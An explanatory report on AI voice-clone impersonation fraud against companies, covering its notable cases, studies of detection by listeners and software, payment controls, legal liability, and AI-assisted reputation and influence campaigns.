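The most detailed account of the sequence comes from an indictment that federal prosecutors in New York unsealed on 5 November 2026. It charges Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit with wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering. Police arrested them in Spain and Britain between June and September, and US extradition requests are pending, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Heaton reports in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026) that none of them has been convicted on these charges and that Sheetrit's lawyers deny them.

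On 8 October 2024, an employee at an investment bank in New York received an email, supposedly from the chief executive, about a deal in progress. According to Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, the sender used an e-signature platform, enclosed a nondisclosure agreement and named an outside lawyer for the employee to call.

The group typically followed such an email with a phone or video call in which AI imitated the chief executive's voice and sometimes face, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The fake executive referred the employee to the supposed lawyer, another member of the group, who explained where to wire the money. The group generally used the names of real lawyers at large firms, so an employee who looked one up would probably find a genuine profile.

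The criminals use authority, secrecy and urgency to pressure the employee. A chief executive can order an unusual payment without giving reasons. The supposed lawyer then seems to vouch for it independently, but belongs to the same gang.

Secrecy discourages the employee from asking anyone else. Soall allegedly kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", which said that the company being bought was publicly listed and that insider-trading rules made confidentiality essential. This is a good excuse because real takeovers do require confidentiality, and leaking news of one can be a crime. If the employee asked whether any colleagues had signed the agreement, the script had the lawyer reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody had signed yet.

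Urgency leaves less time for second thoughts, and a bank has a better chance of recalling a payment if the customer reports it quickly. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre lists typical phrases in *Week 4*, including "I'm counting on you to be discreet" and "Please pay this immediately".

The New York employee authorised a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it for reasons not included in the indictment. Other companies' payments went through, and the group allegedly converted the money into cryptocurrency. Hazan's main role was laundering, according to Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, and he is said to have boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years. A specialist launderer lets a gang collect the money, which voice software can't do.

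Prosecutors put the total at about $129 million. Heaton and Brinsa between them give losses for five victims:

| Victim | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Technology company in Britain | About $11.5 million |
| Pet food company in Florida | $5.2 million |
| Hospital system in Missouri | Nearly $5 million |
| Mutual fund company in Massachusetts | About $4.6 million |
| Bank in Rhode Island | About $2.68 million |

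These losses average $5.8 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, the group had about 22 paying victims. It allegedly targeted thousands of companies, so roughly one in a hundred or fewer paid. Prosecutors may have singled out the largest losses, which would mean there were more victims, but even if the average loss was $1 million, most targets did not pay.

### How firmly is AI use established?

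A victim's statement that the caller sounded exactly like the boss does not prove that software produced the voice. The best evidence would be an expert's analysis of a recording, or the software and voice samples on a suspect's computer. Neither is public for any of the main cases.

| Case | Money sent | Channel | Who says AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, 2019 | $243,000 | Phone | Its insurer |
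| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | HK$200 million | Email, video meeting, instant messages | Police and the company |
| WPP, 2024 | None | WhatsApp, Microsoft Teams | The company |
| Ferrari, 2024 | None | WhatsApp, phone | Press reports |
| Businessman in Schwyz, 2026 | Several million francs | Phone | Swiss authorities |
| Fideuram, Italy, 2026 | About €95 million | WhatsApp, email, phone | Press reports |
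| New York indictment, 2024–26 | About $129 million | Email, phone, video | Prosecutors |

The 2019 case of a British energy company has the weakest evidence, although people often cite it as the first of its kind. The company's head took a call from a man he believed to be the chief executive of its German parent, who asked for an urgent payment to a supplier in Hungary and promised to reimburse it. He paid, and the money moved on to Mexico and then elsewhere. The callers rang again to say they had sent the refund and to ask for another payment. The victim refused because the refund had not arrived and a later call came from an Austrian number, according to Trend Micro's *Unusual CEO Fraud via Deepfake Audio Steals US$243,000 From UK Company*.

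The claim that the criminals used AI comes from a Wall Street Journal interview with Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. The victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Kirsch tried a commercial voice program on himself and found the result convincing. Software could therefore have produced the voice, but so could a good mimic. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that their 2018 system could not reproduce accents, which makes a clone from a short sample less likely. Criminals with hours of recordings, however, could have trained a model on that one voice.

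Human impersonators had already taken much larger sums. From 2015, a French gang posed as the country's defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, by telephone and on video, with one member wearing a silicone mask. They asked wealthy people for secret payments to free hostages and collected more than €50 million. In 2025, Italian businesspeople received similar calls in a cloned voice of their own defence minister, and at least one sent nearly €1 million, according to Richardson.

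The loss at the engineering firm Arup is better documented. An employee in Hong Kong received an email, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about confidential transactions. He was suspicious, but according to Fortune (2024) he set his doubts aside after a video call with people who looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He then made 15 transfers, averaging about HK$13 million each, to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he contacted head office.

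Accounts differ on how the meeting worked. PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Now Fakes the Whole Meeting* describes a fabricated meeting that ran in real time. In *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary said that, according to police, the criminals had made the video in advance from public clips of the company officer. Police said the meeting involved no interaction, and the criminals ended it on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by message. This fits the victim's recollection, reported in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, that the finance chief mostly gave instructions and then left in a hurry.

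In the police account, the fraud was technically simpler, because a recording needs no live conversion of a face or voice. A single question might also have exposed it. Police said only that they "believed" the video was generated this way, but Arup has confirmed that the criminals used fake voices and images, so the use of AI is reasonably well established. Hong Kong police reached a similar view of a second case in May 2024, in which a trading company's employee sent nearly HK$4 million after a video meeting of almost 30 minutes.

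Employees at WPP and Ferrari defeated attempts to use a cloned executive voice. At WPP, an advertising group, criminals set up a WhatsApp account with a photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and arranged a Teams call using a cloned voice and YouTube footage. To get money and personal details, they asked a senior executive to help set up a new business, but the executive refused.

At Ferrari, an executive received WhatsApp messages and then a call about a confidential acquisition. The caller sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and had his southern Italian accent. Bloomberg reported that the executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. The question worked because the answer was private and recent, so the caller could not have learned it from public audio. The evidence that the voice was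 AI-generated comes from what the executive heard. It is stronger than in the 2019 case because he reported a flaw typical of synthetic speech as well as a good likeness.

In a Swiss case that became public in January 2026, the callers imitated the victim's business partner rather than a superior. Over two weeks of calls, an entrepreneur from the canton of Schwyz sent several million francs to an account in Asia and discovered the fraud only after several transfers, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*. The Swiss cyber security centre treats the calls as AI-generated. Someone who knows a voice well is harder to fool than an accounts clerk who has rarely met the boss, and two weeks of conversation is hard to fake with recordings alone. Both points make live voice conversion more likely, though they don't rule out a skilled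 impersonator.

The largest single case of 2026, at the Italian private bank Fideuram, became public seven months after it happened. In February Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the bank, which belongs to the Intesa Sanpaolo group, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the group's chief executive, Carlo Messina. It asked for urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury to save a deal abroad, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). The sender claimed that Intesa could not make the payments alone for practical reasons, according to Avico's *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram* (2026).

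The thieves cloned the voice of a well-known business lawyer, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). They impersonated both a boss and a lawyer, as in the New York indictment. They may have impersonated the chief executive only by text because Molesini knew him too well to be fooled by a clone, but that is a guess. About €95 million left the bank, which has since recovered all but about €36 million, partly with the help of prosecutors in Milan. Molesini later resigned, citing personal reasons.

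The story comes from the newspaper Corriere della Sera, and TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* attributes it to unnamed people familiar with the matter. It is strong evidence that the money was transferred, but weaker evidence of how the criminals produced the voice. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports that two more Italian banks were defrauded of €24 million and €2 million, and that one Israeli is under investigation.

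**The New York indictment.** Investigators may have evidence here that the other cases lack, because they have arrested suspects, but so far prosecutors have only alleged the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that their press release names no tools and calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. A trial could test the claim, but wire fraud covers lies told in any voice, so prosecutors could win without proving that software produced the voice.

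### Could a cloned executive mislead investors?

Criminals could use the same technique to make a chief executive appear to say something false about profits or a merger, and Richardson warns boards about this. There appears to be no public case of a cloned executive moving their own company's share price. The closest real case is the fake video of the head of India's National Stock Exchange recommending shares.

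One reason may be that the payment fraud depends on privacy. Nobody in the meeting with Arup's employee could object, and a promise of secrecy kept anyone who might object from hearing the New York script. A false announcement to investors is public, so the real executive can hear of it and deny it.

A payment fraud can still move a share price once the company discloses it. In January 2016, FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, disclosed a fraud in which criminals had impersonated its chief executive by email. It lost about €50 million, and its shares fell by about 17%. The thieves knew about the loss before other investors and could have bet on the fall, but nothing public suggests that they did. They would have had to guess when the company would disclose the fraud, and disclosure took seven months at Fideuram.

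## How can a company tell a fake caller from a real executive?

A company can try to tell whether the voice is real, or it can verify the request. People are bad at recognizing cloned voices. Software does much better in tests, but it raises too many false alarms to screen every call. Verifying the request, above all by calling the executive back on a number the company already has, would probably have prevented almost every loss described in the previous section.

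### What listeners can hear

An employee who answers a call has to judge whether the voice is the boss's, and may also have to judge whether it is human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested these judgments separately, using a commercial service to clone 220 American voices. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some clips were AI-generated. The median participant answered "same person" for 100% of pairs of genuine clips from one speaker, 83% of pairs that matched a clone with the real speaker, and 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices. In a separate experiment, 300 people judged whether single clips were real or cloned. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would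 give 50%.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested 1,290 listeners, who judged a voice clone and the original speaker to be the same person in 59% of answers. They matched two genuine recordings of one speaker only 69% of the time, and wrongly matched two different people 26% of the time. The rate for clones was therefore about three-quarters of the way from the rate for different people to the rate for the same speaker. The 69% is probably low because the genuine recordings came from different interviews and podcasts. A real executive on a bad line can also sound wrong, so an odd-sounding voice is only weak evidence of a fake.

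Most of these listeners did not know the speakers. An employee may know the boss well, but that might not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies. In one of them, by Barnekow and colleagues, listeners heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and recognised it as fake in only 37% of cases. The businessman from Schwyz paid even though he knew his partner's voice.

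How real a voice sounds also depends on what the listener has just heard. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked 50 British listeners to sort clones from real voices. The listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human. Another 50 heard the same real recordings mixed with generic synthetic voices, which imitated no specific person and were easier to spot, and called 81% of the real voices human. The researchers had edited breaths and hesitations out of every clip, which may have made both real and synthetic voices harder to judge.

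Listeners also seem to be growing more suspicious without becoming more accurate. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game with a similar study from 2021. Players recognised 71.2% of fakes, against 72.9% in 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of real voices as genuine, down from 72.7%. The two studies used different recordings, which may explain some of the drop. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech and a detector for it.

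Training has achieved little so far. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 people about 12 minutes of labelled examples. Their detection of the better clones improved by the equivalent of going from 55% to 57% correct in an evenly balanced test, which was not statistically significant. Müller and Choong's players, who learned the answer after every clip, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after 15, but this may be because weaker players stopped playing.

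None of these people was on a live call with someone who wanted money. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closest by using scam-call scripts, and its listeners were right 37.5% of the time. But the study had only 22 listeners and 16 clips, the AI voices were generic, and the human clips came from two people reading a script, who may have sounded artificial themselves.

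### What a detector measures

Software can check whether a voice matches a particular person or whether a machine produced it. Voice-recognition systems like those some banks use to identify customers check only for a match. They compare lists of numbers like those a cloning system extracts from a recording, and the clone is built to match those numbers. Tang and Groh warn that such a system would probably accept clones, including some that a human listener would reject.

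A deepfake detector looks for traces of synthesis. Like a text detector, it learns from labelled examples and gives each new recording a score. Someone then has to choose the score above which it raises an alarm. Suppose a cautious setting catches 98% of fakes but flags 8% of real voices, while a lenient one catches 90% and flags 2%. At some setting between them, the detector misses the same share of fakes as it flags of real voices, say 5%. That 5% is the equal error rate, the usual measure for comparing detectors. Random guessing has an equal error rate of 50%.

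The main public contest for detecting fake speech is ASVspoof. For its fifth edition, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) collected speech from volunteers in many acoustic conditions and included attacks designed to fool detectors, as described in *ASVspoof 5*. The test set holds 680,774 recordings and includes 16 kinds of attack that were not in the contestants' training data. On these recordings, *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports an equal error rate of 29.12% for the organisers' baseline detector, 2.59% for the best entry and 0.14% for the detector made by the researchers' own company, which made 521 mistakes in all.

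### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

The same Neural Defend detector had an equal error rate of 11.05% on the social media recordings in *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which come from seven platforms and cover 14 languages. Eleven academic detectors had equal error rates between 40% and 50% on these recordings, which is close to guessing. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024. It measured the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real recording, which is 0.5 for guessing. On this measure, freely available audio detectors scored 48% lower than before on average, enough to take one from 0.96 to 0.50. The best of eight commercial audio detectors scored 0.93.

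One cause is that new generators leave different traces, which is also a problem for detectors of AI-written reviews. On ASVspoof 5, the system in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an equal error rate of 0.48% against one kind of attack and 7.74% against another. More training data of the same sort may not help. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), a detector's error rate on real-world fakes stayed at 33% after more laboratory recordings were added to its training. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), the standard test sets contain no speech from several generators released in 2024 and 2025.

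Phone lines are another cause of detector errors, and the one that matters most for fake calls. A traditional phone call carries little sound above about 3,400 hertz, and compression discards more detail, so some of the traces a detector relies on are lost. The detector in *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026), which was trained without phone audio, had an equal error rate of 3.97% on uncompressed recordings, 32.45% over a landline and 41.85% over GSM, an older mobile standard. The problem can be fixed, at least in tests, as Neural Defend's detector had an equal error rate of 0.13% in a test condition that imitates 2G and 3G calls.

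A company must also choose a detector's alarm setting before it knows what kind of fake it will face. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) provides a public leaderboard that ranks detectors by their equal error rate across 14 test sets, with one setting for all of them. The detector in *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) scored 2.14% this way, compared with an average of 1.79% when each set had its own best setting. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports 1.45%, slightly better than the leading commercial systems. These are good results, but most detectors analyse a complete recording, while an employee needs an answer during the call. A leaderboard also can't measure how well a detector catches fakes that a criminal has already tested against it.

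### Ten thousand calls

Suppose a company receives 10,000 calls, five of them fake, and uses a detector that misclassifies 5% of fake calls and 5% of real ones. It will catch four or five of the fakes and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be for a fake call. The same problem arises when AI-written reviews are rare. The table applies other error rates to the same calls.

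| Detector and recordings | Equal error rate | False alarms | Fakes caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend, ASVspoof 5 | 0.14% | 14 | 5.0 |
| Best contest entry, ASVspoof 5 | 2.59% | 259 | 4.9 |
| Neural Defend, social media | 11.05% | 1,104 | 4.4 |
| Detector trained without phone audio, GSM calls | 41.85% | 4,183 | 2.9 |

A request for money is a better signal than the caller's voice. If 200 of the 10,000 callers ask for a payment, including all five impostors, staff can ring back all 200. That takes less work than investigating 500 alarms, and the quality of the voice clone doesn't matter.

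### Checks that don't depend on the voice

The table gives estimates of whether each of five common controls would have stopped the main losses. Published accounts give few details of the firms' payment rules, so some of these controls may have been in place and failed.

| Loss | Call back on a known number | Second approver | Payment limit | Delay for new payees | Private question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
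| British energy firm | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Probably | Probably |
| Arup | Yes | Possibly | Smaller loss | Possibly | Probably |
| Schwyz businessman | Yes | Unlikely | Smaller loss | Unlikely | Probably |
| Fideuram | Yes | Possibly | Smaller loss | Possibly | Probably |
| Victims in the New York indictment | Yes | Possibly | Smaller loss | Possibly | Possibly |

An employee can check a request by calling the executive back on a number from the company's own records. Criminals can forge the number that appears on an employee's screen, but a call the employee makes normally goes to whoever really holds the number. Arup's employee uncovered the fraud by contacting head office, and doing so before the first transfer would have prevented it. In 2013 a caller posing as a supplier asked the oil company Apache to change the supplier's bank details, and a forged letter followed. An Apache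 employee called to check, but used the number on the letter. In the New York scheme, the number in the email led to the gang's "lawyer", and an employee could have reached the real one through the law firm's switchboard.

An employee who has promised secrecy may feel that checking is disloyal. If the company requires a callback for every unusual payment, whoever requests it, the employee can check without accusing anyone.

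A second approver helps only if they check the request independently. In 2014, criminals posing as the president of the software company Medidata emailed an accounts employee about a confidential acquisition, and a supposed lawyer then phoned her. She asked for further approval, but two senior colleagues received the same forged message and approved a transfer of about $4.8 million. When a second request came, one of them noticed a strange reply address, and an email to the real president exposed the fraud. At Fideuram, the person deceived was the chairman, so a second approver would have needed enough authority to refuse him. At the investment bank in New York, the back office was an effective second check.

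**Payment limits** reduce a loss but don't prevent it, and a limit on each transfer does little. Arup's employee made 15 transfers, and a lower limit per transfer might only have led him to make more. If he made them all in one day, a daily limit of HK$20 million on payments to all new payees combined would have capped the loss at a tenth of the actual total.

**Delaying a payment** works when the target soon becomes suspicious. The head of the British energy firm became suspicious when the promised refund failed to arrive, so holding the original payment for a few days might have saved the money. The Schwyz businessman believed his callers for two weeks, so a one-day hold would have changed little.

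Asking the caller a question stopped the Ferrari attempt and might have exposed the fake Arup meeting. Ferrari's executive knew the boss well enough to make one up on the spot, but a clerk who has never met the boss needs a code word agreed in advance. A criminal who is reading the company's email may know that word too. A caller who can persuade a clerk to make a secret payment might also persuade the clerk not to ask for the word.

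### What the authorities advise

On 13 November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, issued an alert that described deepfake fraud schemes and listed warning signs for banks, not for the firms that criminals impersonate. One sign is a customer who wants to switch to another means of communication during a live identity check and blames technical glitches, according to American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise*. Another is a new account that suddenly sends large sums to risky recipients such as cryptocurrency exchanges. Banks must report suspected cases, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024) also advises them to monitor accounts for rapid transactions. Such monitoring could expose the accounts that receive stolen money, such as the five in the Arup case.

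In December 2024, the FBI published a warning aimed mainly at individuals. It advised families to agree on a secret word. It also advised anyone who receives a suspicious call to hang up, look up the organisation's number and ring it. Another suggestion was to limit recordings of one's voice online, which the head of a listed company can hardly do. In 2023, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agency CISA had published a guide for organisations, which recommended using one-time passwords or personal details to confirm who is on a sensitive call.

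A company that has paid a fake caller is more likely to recover the money if it acts quickly. In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore sent about $499,000 to Hong Kong after a fake video meeting, and became suspicious when the callers asked for another $1.4 million. The company's bank alerted the police, and the authorities in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the whole sum within days.

### Who bears the loss

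A company usually bears the loss when someone tricks its employee into sending money. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs wire transfers by businesses. If an employee with authority to pay gives the order, it counts as the company's own, even if somebody deceived the employee. A company can also bear the loss when thieves steal its banking password. In 2010, thieves used the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri firm, to send $440,000 to Cyprus. The firm had declined its bank's offer to require two people for each transfer. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that the bank's security had been commercially reasonable and that Choice Escrow had to bear the loss.

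Suing the bank that received the money is also hard. Studco, a building-products company, paid more than $550,000 into a criminal's account, believing it belonged to a supplier. In 2025 another appeals court held that the receiving credit union could rely on the account number unless it actually knew that the name didn't match. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account before a transfer. This check helps when a criminal poses as a supplier, but not when a fake executive names a shell company that owns the account.

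Britain's Supreme Court decided in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) that a bank doesn't have to question a payment its customer has genuinely authorised. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many customers who were tricked into authorising payments, up to £85,000 each, but the only businesses covered are those with fewer than ten employees.

Whether insurance covers the loss depends on the wording of the policy. Apache and Medidata both claimed on their computer fraud insurance. Apache lost in 2016, because the court treated the forged email as incidental to a payment that Apache itself had authorised. Medidata won in 2018, because the criminals had manipulated its email system so that their messages appeared to come from its president. A cloned voice on an ordinary phone call would resemble Apache's case more than Medidata's. Many insurers now sell separate cover for payments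 that an employee was tricked into making, often with a much lower limit, and some pay only if the employee called back to verify the request. The British energy firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, reportedly paid its claim in full.

Some employers have tried to recover the money from the employee who paid it. Peebles Media, a Scottish publisher, sued a credit controller who had paid about £193,000 on emailed instructions from someone posing as her boss. The bank had refunded part of the money, and the company sought the remaining £108,000 from her. A judge rejected the claim in 2019.

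## Who runs online campaigns against a company's reputation, and how?

An attack on a company's reputation has to reach the public, whereas a cloned voice only has to fool one employee in private. People known to have tried such attacks include a Reddit user who invented a whistleblower, Chinese contractors with government clients, and two people in Shanghai who smeared carmakers to earn money from clicks. Companies often suspect a rival, but there is rarely proof.

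### A whistleblower who did not exist

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer for a large, unnamed food delivery app alleged that the app gave each driver a "desperation score". Drivers who accepted badly paid orders without hesitating supposedly got a high score and stopped seeing better ones. The user also alleged that the company slowed ordinary deliveries by five to ten minutes to make priority orders look fast (Pringle, 2026, *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim*). The post received more than 87,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew over 36 million views, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax*. DoorDash and Uber both denied that the post was about them.

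Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, contacted the user hoping for a scoop. According to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the user sent him a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the following day, an 18-page "confidential" paper about the scoring system, full of charts and formulas. Newton admits that the paper fooled him at first because he didn't have the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

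Newton became suspicious when the user could not suggest a single colleague who might explain the paper. The paper also supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including those unrelated to its supposed subject. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company told Newton that such firms run narrow experiments and don't put sinister plans in writing. Newton uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect SynthID, the hidden watermark Google puts in images its models produce. According to Gemini, Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user said goodbye and later deleted the messaging account.

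The watermark shows only that the badge was made with AI. A model probably also wrote the paper, and perhaps the post, which was in much better English than the user's messages, but nobody has proved either. The watermark test would have found nothing if the hoaxer had used an image generator that doesn't add watermarks.

The story was believable because delivery companies had done similar things. DoorDash had used customers' tips to cover part of its drivers' guaranteed pay, and Uber had run a secret system, Greyball, to evade law enforcement. The forged paper referred to "Greyballing". The subject was also topical because a California law that applies from 2026 prohibits delivery platforms from using tips to offset base pay. Newton says that for most of his career he would have trusted the paper largely because forging it would have taken so long. He estimates that forging it with AI takes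 minutes.

The hoaxer's motive is unknown. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that he assumed it was a prank.

### Campaigns linked to China

Covert state-linked attacks on companies predate ChatGPT. The 2022 campaign against the mining company Lynas Rare Earths later spread to Canada's Appia Rare Earths & Uranium and the American company USA Rare Earth, after both were involved in plans for new production in North America. Zhang (2022), in *The CCP’s information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas*, reports that most of the fake accounts posed as Western women. They called for a boycott, warned investors not to buy Lynas shares and replied within a few days to every tweet with the #Lynas hashtag. They sometimes mistakenly targeted tweets that tagged Mark Lynas, an environmental writer unconnected to the company.

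Like the Reddit hoaxer, these operators started from a real dispute. Malaysians had raised concerns in 2019 about health risks from Lynas's refinery in their country. Several reviews, including one by the International Atomic Energy Agency, then found that the company complied with the rules. The fake accounts combined photographs of the 2019 protests with pictures of people with unrelated illnesses, including a child who lived near a mine in Guatemala. One account invited people to protests dated three years earlier. Others pretended to be Texans in a public Facebook group of 1,200 people opposed to Lynas, according to Vumetric's *Pro-China Group Uses Dragonbridge Campaign to Target Rare Earth Mining Companies* (2022).

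Lynas and Appia told Reuters that they had learned of the campaign from the security firm Mandiant, so it can't have done them much harm (*Pro-China digital campaign targets mining firms*). Amanda Lacaze, the chief executive of Lynas, later said the posts were easy to spot because their messages were "exactly the same" (Mining Weekly, *China-linked bots attacking rare earths producer ‘every day’*). A language model can remove that clue by wording each post differently, as it does for fake reviews.

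The operators OpenAI exposed in June 2026 had such a model. OpenAI called their two campaigns "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". The people behind the posts about data centres probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Many of their posts concerned an auction that sets what PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Their complaint had a factual basis, since the auction price had hit its cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day.

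OpenAI could not establish who employed the "Tech and Tariffs" group. Its members used terms typical of China's public security system, and one called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese name for coordinated accounts that flood a site with comments. They asked for cartoons about American tariffs that would show President Trump but never Xi Jinping.

The false claims on X that ChatGPT users' data had leaked began in late 2025. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written them, so it had no ChatGPT records to connect them to the tariff campaign and relied on the accounts' public behaviour. Some of the accounts had reposted a message that the tariff group had written with ChatGPT, and accounts from both groups, all of them new, had quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours.

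This makes a single operator likely, but a bot farm that sells reposts to several customers would leave the same traces. X appears to have suspended the accounts independently, which supports OpenAI's judgement that they were fake but not its view of who ran them. OpenAI was both the victim and the investigator, and outsiders can't inspect the ChatGPT accounts it used as evidence against the tariff group.

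On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which 200 had posted about data centres and electricity prices. According to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched an archive of suspended accounts for an unusual hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He concluded that the accounts belonged to the campaign OpenAI had already described. His search covered fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, so some of the others may have drawn engagement. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no engagement figures and didn't explain what the other accounts were doing, although its headline describes the bots as posting to thousands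 of followers.

### When exposing a campaign hurts its sincere allies

Findings like these are useful to a company with many real critics. In an August 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since the spring, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). In June, a US House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers to brief it on foreign propaganda against data centres. Its letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. Nothing in OpenAI's or X's findings supports the idea that China helped to block those projects, though a reader could easily take the letter to mean that.

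Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. X belongs to Elon Musk, whose AI businesses need data centres. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who froze data-centre construction in his state in August, said China was trying to influence the debate but that he acted because of what Texans told him.

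Renée DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, makes the most detailed case for caution in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. In 2022, Twitter gave her team the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes. DiResta argues that effort is not evidence of impact, and compares the talk of Chinese bots with the way some on the American left blamed "Russian bots" after 2016. She still wants platforms to remove failed networks before they build a following.

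Platforms used to let outside researchers check such findings, but X has published no data on the 200,000 accounts. DiResta has a personal stake in this argument, since political pressure helped close her observatory. But Linvill's search shows that one outsider with an archive can add a lot.

OpenAI was more careful than the politicians who cited it, describing the debate over US data centers as legitimate and reporting that the posts had drawn almost no attention. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said the debate "existed already", according to Gadget Review's *China Used ChatGPT to Stoke US Data Center Backlash, But Nobody Listened*.

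### Activists, rivals and people who do it for money

Activists have also used forgery against companies. In January 2013 Jonathan Moylan, an Australian anti-coal campaigner, sent out a fake press release in which the bank ANZ announced that it had withdrawn a A$1.2 billion loan to the mining company Whitehaven Coal on environmental grounds. News outlets reported it, and Whitehaven's shares fell by almost 9% before trading stopped. Moylan, who had not traded the shares, pleaded guilty to spreading false information and received a 20-month sentence, but the judge released him at once on condition of good behaviour. He carried out the hoax with one convincing page and no AI. There appears to be no comparable case on record of activists using generative AI against a company. Most activism against companies is open and honest, and the fake accounts in the Lynas campaign also wronged real activists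 by using their protests.

Rivals have an obvious motive, and the clearest case of one company paying for covert comments about another comes from Taiwan. In October 2013 the country's Fair Trade Commission fined Samsung's local subsidiary NT$10 million, about $340,000. OpenTide Taiwan, a public relations firm linked to Samsung, had hired people to praise Samsung's phones on an online forum and compare them with competitors' phones, without disclosing the payments. The commission traced about 200 accounts and the payments from OpenTide to the writers, some of whom admitted being paid. It also found that OpenTide had sent Samsung weekly and monthly reports, so Samsung knew about the work (Taipei Times, 2013).

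It is less clear that Samsung's campaign against its Taiwanese rival HTC was a proven smear. *Samsung fined $340,000 for astroturfing in Taiwan* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013) reported that Samsung's subsidiary had admitted hiring students to post false reports that HTC phones were "constantly crashing". AP's *Taiwan body fines Samsung for blasting local rival* reported that the fine was for undermining HTC's reputation, but the commission's spokesman said it could not call the conduct defamatory because HTC had refused to clarify the allegations. The ruling therefore establishes that Samsung paid for hidden comments about a rival, while the evidence that they were false is the subsidiary's own admission.

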